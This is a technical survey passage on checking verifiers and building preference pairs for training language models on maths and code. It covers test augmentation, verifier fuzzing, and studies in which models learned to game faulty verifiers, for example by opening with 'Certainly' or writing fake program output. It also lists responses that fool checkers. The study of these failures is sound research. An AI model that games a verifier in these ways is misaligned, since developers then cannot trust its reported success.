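### Adding tests for code

Unit tests pass wrong programs when they leave out the inputs on which those programs fail. The obvious remedy is to add tests. When a correct solution exists, it can supply the expected outputs for new inputs, as in the function-level experiment described earlier. *GenX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on a cut-down version of a collection of programming problems and raised the average number of tests per problem from 1.4 to 184, compared with about 5 in the original collection.

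New tests can also be wrong. A test's input might break the rules of the problem, or the test might accept only one of several valid answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an attempt to repair weak test suites with tests written by a language model. Of those tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, guarded against this by using many human solutions labelled correct or wrong. They first reran these solutions on the original tests to confirm the labels. A language model then wrote ten programs per problem to generate inputs, and the researchers kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output. This added 430,215 correctness tests.

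When a solution labelled correct fails a new test, the test, the label or the problem itself could be at fault. Chambon and colleagues therefore removed some tests, labels and problems, which made the remaining labels cleaner but left only 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems.

*EngiWorld* (2026), a set of tasks in professional engineering software, checks that each verifier passes the reference solution and fails deliberately flawed ones. If a task has several valid solutions, the verifier must pass the alternatives too. People decide the expected results before running the verifier, so its output can't influence them. All 96 reference solutions in the audit passed, but only after review and repair.

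A check can pass all of this and still cover only part of the task, a problem that a later section takes up.

### Fuzzing the verifier

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to find its bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates responses that a verifier might misjudge. For maths, a response might give two contradictory answers or mention the right number before settling on a wrong one. For code, it might print the expected output without computing it, or work only for the inputs in the visible tests. The ordinary verifier and a stricter version then both check each response. If the ordinary one passes a response that the stricter one fails, the ordinary one probably has a bug.

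Ray planted bugs in several verifiers and removed the bugs one at a time. A maths verifier that accepted the first number anywhere in the response passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. A code verifier that accepted printed text passed 55 of 100 wrong programs. When it checked only returned values, it passed 26, and with hidden tests it passed none.

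Because Ray wrote both the bugs and the attacks, these numbers show which repairs help but don't measure how often real verifiers fail. A test on existing software is more informative. The library math-verify, one of those Xin tested, passed 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker passed none of the 60, and both passed all 40 correct responses.

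The stricter checker also failed to read 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify. None of the 24 was correct, so the strictness caused no false negatives in this test, but it could with more varied responses. Another program in the study had no false positives only because it could not read any of the 80 responses it received. A false-positive rate means little unless the developer also reports how many responses got a verdict.

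Finding a bug of this kind takes very little searching. When Ray's program tried responses at random from a fixed list, it fooled the faulty maths verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. If the verifier is a language model, the list should include an empty response and a single punctuation mark. Gupta and Joshi report that some of these verifiers accept a response containing only a colon.

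Fuzzing finds errors the verifier can make, while sampling measures how often the model's outputs trigger them. A bug that the model never triggers adds no wrong labels to a fixed set of pairs, but it may still matter under RLVR, where the model could trigger it later in training.

### Random errors and persistent ones

How much error training can tolerate depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern. If errors are random, the same wrong response might pass the first time it is scored and fail the second. Persistent errors recur whenever a response has a certain property, such as a particular format or word.

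Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they chose at random whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of responses. Without errors, the model's average score on 90 other problems was 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within one point of that, though the confidence interval at 20% allows for a loss of 2.9 points. With 30% reversed, the score was two points lower. Later papers usually give 15% as the error rate that training can tolerate.

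GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so reversing every result in a group exactly reverses the push on each response. If this happens 20% of the time, the wrong pushes cancel out an equal share of the right ones, leaving 60% of the original push on average.

Errors that affected individual responses did more harm. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the best score by 3 to 5 points in two models, though with only one or two runs each. These errors change the ranking within a group instead of flipping all of it.

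When errors occur at random across individual responses, the two error rates combine into a single number. In the earlier example, correct responses earn an average reward of 0.98 and wrong ones earn 0.10. The model learns which is better from the gap between them, $1 - f - n = 0.88$. According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model learns if the gap is positive, more slowly as it shrinks, and gets worse if it is negative. The paper's experiments on code broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi report that at a gap of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. So when training has a fixed length, random errors can also lower the final result.

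Persistent errors can do much more harm. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, where a perfect verifier is easy to write, using verifiers with deliberately added faults. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to use another format and ended up about as accurate as usual. When it rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.

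False positives were more harmful. In one set of runs, the verifier passed any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and then mostly worked through the sum properly, but it stopped improving early because every response now earned the full reward. In another set, the word was "python", and the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by a made-up output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

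Both faults rewarded a single word, but the two words came with different habits. Before training, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses with a given phrase were better or worse than average. Phrases that were common at the start led to collapse if they were associated with worse responses, and to a plateau if they were associated with better ones. Rare phrases associated with worse responses usually faded without doing harm.

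The initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained models would be. One faulty verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. When the researchers changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made fewer mistakes at the start, but the trained models were worse. An audit should therefore record what the false positives have in common as well as how many there are.

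### A test suite with natural errors

Egashira and colleagues invented the faults they studied, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) used a test suite that developers train on. The suite comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Some wrong programs pass the original tests, and they pass every time, so these errors are persistent.

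Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 of the problems. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and only from the MBPP+ tests in the other. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each condition. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analysis in writing before there were any results. The analysis tested whether training on the weak original tests would lower the model's score on other problems by 1.5 points or more.

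Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and recorded what share of those passing the original tests failed the MBPP+ tests. This audit predicted well which problems would produce false rewards. Its results had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training, and 0.79 after controlling for problem difficulty. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

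The errors were also concentrated in a minority of problems, which an average error rate would not show. About two-thirds of the problems had no measured false positives, and repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the total.

Sixteen samples were too few for some hard problems. Only programs that pass can reveal a false positive, and on a few problems just one to four programs passed. If four pass and all four are correct, the true share of false positives among passing programs could still be as high as 60%. Programs sampled during training later exposed errors on 74 problems that the audit had marked as clean.

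A program that passes the original tests but fails the MBPP+ tests may still be correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs that had earned a reward, using written rules that a person approved problem by problem, and found that only 47.57% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because an added test was faulty, used an invalid input, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The estimate fell from an initial 68.84% as Zhang identified more of these cases. A developer who assumes a stricter check is always right may therefore count about twice as many false positives as there are.

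Even so, the weak tests did little measurable damage. On 292 problems outside the training set, the model trained on the MBPP+ tests scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the original tests, with an upper limit of 0.75 points. The original tests mainly inflated the training score, by 8.37 points.

The share of false positives among rewarded programs also barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. On the problem with the most verified errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that training rewarded mistakes the model was already making and did not teach it to look for weak tests. Two other small models gave similar results, with audit correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 and verified-wrong shares of 45% and 63%.

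The result offers only limited reassurance, because the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the programs were short. Training also improved the main model by under 3 points on MBPP problems it had not trained on and under 2 on a second set, so there was little gain for bad rewards to reduce. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain.

Zhang also ran two of the models for 800 steps on the same 250 problems and again saw no growth in false positives, although a moderate rise could easily have gone undetected in one of them. A larger model, or one working on longer programs, might find ways to pass weak tests that these models did not find. The evidence on whether performance suffers on the affected kinds of problem is also mixed. In an analysis that Zhang added after seeing the data, the main model did 1.6 points worse on held-out problems with weak tests, but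 another model did better on them.

Zhang's findings are consistent with those of Egashira and colleagues if what matters is whether the model can learn to trigger an error. Writing "python" is easy to learn and works on every problem. The gaps in the MBPP tests differ from one problem to the next, so there is no single trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi reach the same view in their survey, but they note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on maths or code.

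### What carries over to fixed pairs

All of these training experiments used RLVR, but the measurements apply unchanged to fixed preference pairs because they concern the verifier and the untrained model. The number a developer building pairs needs most is the share of passing responses that a stricter check would fail, which Zhang's audit reports.

The effects on training are inferred. With fixed pairs, the verifier labels each response once, so a random error stays in the data and the model sees it on every pass. Random errors can still partly cancel out across different pairs. The runaway process behind the "python" collapse can't occur in the same way, because the model gets no reward for new responses that trigger the fault. It can still learn a bad habit from the fixed pairs if enough of the chosen responses share one.

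Most direct experiments on label errors in DPO swap the labels in a share of the pairs. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with DPO beat a fixed competitor 83.0% of the time with 10% of labels swapped and 79.6% with 30% swapped, compared with 47.7% before training. The effect was more serious in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where accuracy at telling the better response from the worse fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of swapped labels rose from zero to 40%. Guessing would score 50%.

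It is unclear whether patterned errors are worse than random ones for DPO. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated both kinds by swapping labels. Its method, which gives doubtful labels less weight, improved on plain DPO more when the swaps were random than when they depended on features of the responses. This compares two methods and doesn't directly measure the harm from each kind of error, but it gives no sign that the ranking from RLVR holds for DPO.

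Swapped labels are also a poor model of a verifier's mistakes. In the worked example, only 2 pairs in 1,000 were swapped, while 288 contained two wrong responses. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) comes closer by treating each pair as correctly labelled, swapped or tied, since two wrong responses are tied on correctness. It uses the policy's own probabilities to decide which case applies, so it may miss a mistake that the policy shares with the verifier.

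In Zhang's study, the closest equivalent to such a pair is a group in which every passing program is a false positive. These made up 11.9% of the main model's groups that had any passing programs, and the damage was too small to detect. That suggests a modest share of such pairs would do little harm when the wrong answers have nothing in common. If they share a feature, such as an early mention of the right number, DPO tends to push the model towards it, and the developer should fix the verifier before building any pairs. A developer who later regenerates the pairs from the trained model also has to repeat the audit, because the new responses may contain errors that the first sample did not.

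## Building the pairs from metric scores

Once a developer has a good enough metric, its scores still have to become pairs. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, normally from the model that will go into training.
2. Score every response with the metric.
3. Split the responses into passes and fails, or rank them if the scores are graded.
4. Pair a higher-scoring response (chosen) with a lower-scoring one (rejected) from the same prompt.
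5. Filter out unsuitable pairs, such as those with very long responses.

The pairing and filtering rules deserve care because one rule can produce a much better model than another from the same responses and scores.

### The standard recipe for right and wrong answers

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) gave this procedure its standard form for problems with a known answer. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, and about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The model generated 30 solutions to each problem, and a program compared each final answer with the known one.

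The researchers put each problem's correct solutions in one set and its wrong solutions in another. They then paired solutions from the two sets in order, returning to the start of a set when it ran out, until they had ten pairs per problem. With 24 correct and 6 wrong solutions, for example, the ten pairs contain ten different correct solutions, and each wrong solution appears once or twice. After dropping overlong solutions and problems with no wrong solutions, they had 55,000 to 60,000 pairs in total.

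Because plain DPO can make the chosen response less probable along with the rejected one, Pang and colleagues added a likelihood term, which rewards the model for making the chosen response more probable in its own right:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

Here $|y_c|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens (words or word pieces). The weight $\alpha$ was 1 in all the paper's experiments, and $\beta$ was 0.1 on GSM8K.

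The new likelihood term has a small effect that stays constant during training. For a 100-token response, raising the log-probability by 1 lowers this term by 0.01. The same increase lowers the DPO loss by about 0.05 at the start of training, but by only about 0.005 once the margin has grown to 3, so the likelihood term then has the stronger effect.

Pang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for several rounds, each time sampling new solutions from the latest model. They also tried it on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives the share of test questions that the model answered correctly:

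| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the chosen responses only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| Plain DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 86.2% | 19.9% |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 86.7% | 20.8% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | – | – |

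On the same GSM8K pairs, plain DPO gained 6 points and DPO with the likelihood term gained 17.5. Plain DPO gained nothing on MATH. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO produced most of the gain, and the likelihood term added only 2 points.

The probabilities of the training responses suggest why the likelihood term helps. The correct GSM8K solutions became less probable during training with plain DPO, but more probable when the term was added. Training only to imitate the correct solutions raised the probability of the wrong ones almost as much, presumably because two attempts at the same problem by the same model share a lot of text. The rejected responses are included to keep the probability of wrong solutions down.

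Imitating the chosen responses first and then running plain DPO did not work either, scoring 60.3% on GSM8K. Pang and colleagues leave open whether the term is necessary when the responses come from other models, since theirs came mostly from the model being trained and were already fairly probable.

Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the GSM8K score from 73.1% to 74.8%, but a second round with newly generated solutions raised it more.

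### Which prompts give a pair

A prompt gives a pair only if at least one response passes and at least one fails. If each of $N$ responses passes independently with probability $p$, all of them pass with probability $p^N$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. That leaves

$$\text{share of prompts that give a pair} = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Pass rate on the prompt | 4 responses | 8 responses | 30 responses |
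|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 8% | 26% |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 34% | 79% |
| 20% or 80% | 59% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Dropping prompts whose responses all pass or all fail shifts the data towards medium difficulty. Suppose a fifth of the prompts have a pass rate of 50%, and the rest are split equally between pass rates of 5% and 95%. With eight responses per prompt, 47% of the prompts give a pair, and medium prompts make up 42% of those, compared with 20% of the original set.

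A weak model mostly loses hard prompts this way, so its training data is easier than the original collection, while a strong model mostly loses easy prompts. On ARC-Challenge, Pang and colleagues' pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model improved and gave too few wrong answers. For the third round, they had raised the sampling temperature, which makes responses more varied, from 0.8 to 1.3.

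Some pairing rules shift the data further towards prompts with middling pass rates. *HS-STaR* (2025), a method in which a model trains on its own solutions, uses each response only once, so the number of pairs for a prompt equals the number of correct or wrong responses, whichever is smaller. With eight responses, a prompt with a 50% pass rate gives 2.9 pairs on average, and one with a 5% pass rate gives 0.4. The rule also ranks the correct and wrong responses separately by a reward model's score and pairs them from the top, so the rejected responses are the highest-scoring wrong answers.

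A developer can recover hard prompts by sampling more responses. At a pass rate of 5%, 45 responses give a 90% chance of at least one pass, but at 1% the same chance takes 230. The verifier's mistakes limit how much this helps. If the model never solves a prompt and the verifier passes 10% of wrong responses, the prompt yields a pair 57% of the time with 8 responses and 96% of the time with 30, and both responses in every such pair are wrong. Extra sampling on hard prompts is worthwhile only if the verifier's false-positive rate is well below the model's success rate on them.

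The chosen response can also come from a source other than the model. GSM8K includes a human-written solution to each problem, and Pang and colleagues always added it to the correct set. If all 30 of the model's attempts at a problem were wrong, the human solution was the chosen response in all ten pairs. However, human text then appears only among the chosen responses, so the model may learn to copy its style as well as its reasoning. ARC-Challenge has no written solutions, so Pang and colleagues left out the questions the model never solved.

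### Choosing from graded scores

If the metric gives a graded score, such as the number of tests passed, each prompt can yield many possible pairs. The most common choice is to pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, often out of five. Sampling more responses should give better pairs, because the best response improves and the gap between the highest and lowest scores widens.

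Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses per prompt brought no steady improvement, and some models got worse. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO, pairing the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest, and increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of 805 questions on which an AI judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for length.

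To find out which pairs work best, they took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven positions in the scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They then trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings.

The best pairings usually had a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean, not the lowest-scoring one. The chosen response could be either the highest-scoring one or one about two standard deviations above the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest. When the two responses had closer scores, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6%. No pairing made a model worse than it had been before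 DPO.

Pairing the best response with the worst produced the lowest training loss but not the best models. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting. The model can very easily distinguish the two responses in such a pair, and it may learn little from doing so.

They recommend choosing the highest-scoring response from all the samples and rejecting the lowest-scoring response from only five. With 400 responses per prompt, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the best response was paired with the worst. The lowest of five is only a rough substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest of five would average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of 30 about 2.0 and the lowest of 200 about 2.7. Avoiding the very lowest scores may matter more than rejecting a response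 at an exact distance below the mean.

All of these scores came from reward models, so it is uncertain whether the result holds for task metrics. The question does not arise with a pass-or-fail check. The result is at least plausible for code, because the program with the lowest score may not even start, and a model can probably learn more from one that runs but fails four tests out of ten.

Many developers also require a minimum difference between the two scores. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set of rules in *LLM-jp-4*, a report on a family of Japanese language models. They sampled four responses per prompt, and an AI judge scored each from 1 to 10. They paired the best response with the worst only if the best scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5 give a pair. Scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8 do not, because the gap is only 1, and neither do scores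 of 6, 3, 3 and 2, because the best score is not above 6.

A minimum score for the preferred response is useful because the label in a pair shows only which response is better, not whether it is good. Without a minimum, the model would learn to imitate the best response even when all of them are bad. An exact check already sets a minimum, because only a correct response can outscore another, but a count of passed tests does not.

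Requiring a minimum score difference removes even more of the easy prompts. Liu and colleagues used these rules for two models, each at three settings for how long it reasons before answering. From their Japanese maths problems, the smaller model produced 2,251 pairs at the lowest setting, 1,200 at the middle one and 478 at the highest. The larger model produced 1,328, 750 and 324. The counts probably fall because the responses get better, and four correct solutions tend to get similar scores.

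### Matching the lengths

DPO sums log-probabilities over the tokens in a response, so a small change per token has a larger total effect on a long response. If training lowers every token's log-probability by 0.01, a 300-token response loses 3 and a 30-token response loses 0.3. When the rejected responses are usually longer, the model can widen the margin by making long text less probable, regardless of its content.

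This can happen even when the check is exact and doesn't depend on length. In the code pairs from the reward model tests described earlier, the incorrect program was usually the longer one. Training on such pairs could teach a model to favour short programs as well as correct ones. The problem is easy to look for by counting how often the chosen response is the longer of the two, and a share far from half is a warning.

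Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A developer who has many correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt can instead pair a correct response with the incorrect one closest in length, and so lose less data.

Another option is to rewrite the responses. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained models with DPO to judge answers to legal questions. In some of their pairs, the better response was a short refusal to answer because the evidence was insufficient, and the worse one was a long, invented answer. They rewrote refusals and faulty answers to resemble good answers in length and structure, but kept the original faults.

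Before training, the model Ministral-8B picked the better response in 59.3% of the legal test pairs. Training on the original pairs raised this to 61.9%, and training on the length-balanced ones raised it to 81.8%. A smaller model, Gemma 2-2B, started at 61.8% and reached 63.6% with the original pairs and 81.1% with the length-balanced ones. These figures measure how well the models judge answers, and the models may not write better answers as a result.

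### Ranking by several checks at once

Many tasks have more than one check. A program has to pass several tests, and a response may have to meet requirements on length, language and layout. Before building pairs, the developer needs a rule for comparing responses that pass different checks.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give an example with three programs and three tests. Program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. Five common rules give different pairs:

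| Rule | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| All checks must pass | None |
| Number of checks passed | A over B, A over C |
| Weighted sum, with test 3 counting three times | B over A, B over C, A over C |
| Ordered rule: test 1 first, then test 2, then test 3 | A over B, A over C, C over B |
| Pareto ranking | A over C |

Requiring every check to pass matches the goal most closely, since a program that fails one test is still wrong. But a prompt gives no pairs if none of its responses pass every check. Counting passes avoids that problem but treats all checks as equally important, which they may not be. For example, ten tests of ordinary inputs can outweigh the one test that catches a serious bug.

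A weighted sum lets the developer decide how much each metric counts. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) scored each tutor message on the predicted chance that the student's next answer would be correct, and on GPT-4o's rating of the teaching, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They weighted each score by 0.5 and paired two messages only if their totals differed by more than 0.1.

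The weights can decide which response is preferred. Suppose one message scores 0.9 for the student's next answer and 0.3 for teaching, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the totals are 0.60 and 0.55, too close for a pair. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 0.72 and 0.53, and the first message is preferred. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, they are 0.42 and 0.58, and the second is preferred. Scarlatos and colleagues used models to produce both scores, but the same arithmetic applies to exact checks.

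*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) builds a separate set of pairs from each score and mixes the two sets in a fixed ratio, such as 4,000 pairs from one and 6,000 from the other. It doesn't add the scores, so they don't need to be on the same scale. But the mixture can contain the same two responses in opposite orders, if each response is better on a different score.

An ordered rule compares responses on the most important check and moves to the next one only if they tie. The earlier suggestion for maths, an answer matcher first and then a reward model, is also an ordered rule. Franzone and colleagues used one for their legal pairs, with labels from an AI judge. If the retrieved passages contained the answer, the rule compared responses first on whether they attempted an answer, then on whether the passages supported it, then on whether it was correct, and finally on whether it was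 complete. If the passages did not contain the answer, the rule favoured a refusal over any attempt.

They applied this rule to 3,600 comparisons. About two-thirds were ties, leaving 1,220 pairs. Because the rule put support before correctness, a well-supported answer with the wrong conclusion would beat a correct answer with an unsupported detail. That order may be right for legal research, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

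Pareto ranking compares responses without setting priorities among the checks. One response beats another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. In the example, A beats C, but B can't be ranked against either. If one response beats another this way, it also scores higher under any set of positive weights.

Adding checks leaves fewer usable pairs. If each response passes each check independently half the time, one of two responses will do at least as well on every check and better on at least one in 59% of cases with three checks, 41% with five and 11% with ten. In practice, results on different checks tend to be correlated, so the actual percentages will be higher. Even 11% gives far more training data than waiting for a response that passes all ten checks, which at these rates would happen once in 1,024 responses.

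Yamashita and colleagues built Partial-Order Likelihood Policy Optimization (POLPO), a training method based on Pareto rankings. It extends DPO from single pairs to groups of responses, and raises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with the known comparisons. For the three programs, these are all the rankings that place A before C, wherever B falls.

The first test of POLPO was a small program-writing task with 60 inputs, each used as one check. The program had to return "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 attempts. GRPO never reached that level in 512,000 attempts when it was rewarded only for complete success. It did so in 7 of 15 runs when the reward was the share of checks passed.

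A high share of passed checks can hide failure on a rare input. In one of the slow cases, the two numbers were 3 and 11, and 33 was the only input divisible by both. After 153,600 attempts, programs from GRPO with the share of passed checks as the reward were right on 98% of inputs on average, but they handled 33 correctly only 0.03% of the time.

The differences were smaller on real tasks. The table gives the share of problems where the response passed every check. APPS, like MBPP, is a collection of programming problems, and IFM5 and MulDimIF contain instructions with several constraints.

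| Training | MBPP | APPS | IFM5 | MulDimIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 20.5% | 27.1% | 57.3% |
| GRPO, all checks must pass | 41.5% | 23.6% | 56.4% | 88.3% |
| GRPO, share of checks passed | 42.5% | 23.3% | 57.1% | 89.1% |
| DPO on Pareto pairs | 39.7% | 21.7% | 61.0% | 89.0% |
| POLPO | 44.7% | 25.9% | 61.3% | 90.1% |

Ordinary DPO on Pareto pairs did well on IFM5 but worse than GRPO on code. None of these runs used DPO with pairs from another ranking rule, so they do not show whether Pareto pairs are better than pairs based on a count of checks passed. The closest comparison is a version of POLPO that ranked responses by the share of checks passed, which scored 42.0% on MBPP, against 44.7% for the Pareto version. With a larger model the two scored 67.4% and 67.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. All the methods sampled new responses throughout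 training, which a fixed set of pairs does not allow.

Pareto ranking is a cautious choice when there are only a few checks, because it adds no preference that the checks do not support. It may leave too few pairs when there are many checks, and an ordered rule then has the advantage that its priorities are easy to read and dispute.

### Majority votes when there is no answer key

When a prompt has a definite answer that nobody has written down, a majority vote among the model's own responses can supply a provisional one. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, a single response from the starting model was right on 55.6% of GSM8K problems, while the most common answer among 32 responses was right on 70.7%. A developer can treat responses with the most common answer as correct and the rest as wrong, then build pairs as before.

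*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) trained models to prefer consistent answers to inconsistent ones. It reports gains on GSM8K, MATH and a set of logic puzzles from training without an answer key, and further gains when some prompts had known answers.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons the vote can be wrong. The model may favour the right answer overall while the sample happens to favour another, in which case more votes help. Or the model may favour a wrong answer, in which case more votes do harm.

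When a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 9 responses is wrong 27% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 is wrong 15% of the time. If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is wrong 73% of the time with 9 responses and 85% with 25. When there are many possible answers, the vote can be right even if the model is usually wrong, provided that its mistakes are scattered among different answers.

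A wrong vote does more damage than most verifier mistakes. A false positive from a verifier usually pairs two wrong responses, but a wrong vote puts every correct response on the rejected side. Suppose 35% of responses give the same wrong answer, 20% give the right one and the other 45% give various wrong ones. All the chosen responses are then wrong, and 31% of the rejected ones are correct.

A larger majority makes the same result more likely if the vote is repeated, but a confident model can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues use the size of the majority only to reduce the effect of unlucky samples. When the vote is close, their version of DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks in the labelled order, so the prompt changes the model less. On 83 competition problems, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 34.3% to 45.8%, compared with 42.0% when the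 weighting ignored the size of the majority.

It does nothing about questions on which the model favours a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME25, a set of 30 difficult competition problems that it initially answered correctly 0.8% of the time. Nearly all the votes were wrong. During training, the model's responses became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero. A Llama model that started at 0.3% also collapsed, but a 7-billion-parameter model that started at 6.1% reached 13.3%.

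These models trained on the questions they were later tested on, without seeing the answers, and voted again after every update. A fixed set of pairs uses a single vote, so errors cannot compound through repeated voting, but the wrong pairs from that vote stay in the data.

Before relying on votes, a developer should find the correct answers to a sample of prompts and measure how often the vote is right at each size of majority. The sample should include only prompts that give pairs. Prompts with unanimous votes give none, and they are mostly easy prompts that the vote gets right, so including them would overstate the vote's accuracy on the training data. If the vote is right on 71% of all prompts, and 30% of prompts have votes that are unanimous and correct, the vote is right on only about 59% of the prompts used for training.

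## Regenerating pairs, or rewarding the metric directly

Developers must also decide how often to build pairs. With fixed pairs, the model answers every prompt and the verifier scores the answers before training starts, and training doesn't use the metric after that. With regenerated pairs, the current model periodically answers a new batch of prompts during training, and the verifier scores those answers. Online DPO does this at every step. RLVR also scores new responses throughout training, but it doesn't need pairs.

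### Fresh pairs in maths training

Lanchantin and colleagues compared these options on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using math-verify to check answers. Their problems came from NuminaMath, a public collection. They removed proofs because an answer matcher can't check them, multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and computer-generated problems because their answers may be wrong. That left about 261,000 problems. After training, each model answered every test problem 50 times, and the table gives the average share of correct answers. Math500 and AMC23 are sets of competition problems.

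| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test problems | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, new pairs every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, new pairs every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Fixed pairs gained 6.3 points on Math500, a little over half the gain from online DPO. The other four methods are too close to rank. The difference between 58.9% and 58.7% is one problem in 500, and the standard errors of 1 to 2 points don't include the variation between training runs.

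Training on pairs up to 100 steps old therefore caused no measurable loss in performance. With 64 prompts per step, the developer can generate and score responses to 6,400 prompts in parallel without waiting for each update.

In the maths runs with regenerated pairs, Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model along with the model that wrote the responses. The run with fixed pairs kept the original reference model, so part of the gap may come from updating the reference model rather than from regenerating the pairs.

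### The same comparison with a reward model

The gap remained in the open-ended runs, where the reference model stayed fixed. These runs used 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, and a smaller version of the Athene reward model supplied the scores. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
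|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new pairs every 10 steps | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new pairs every 5 steps | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 | 54.3 |

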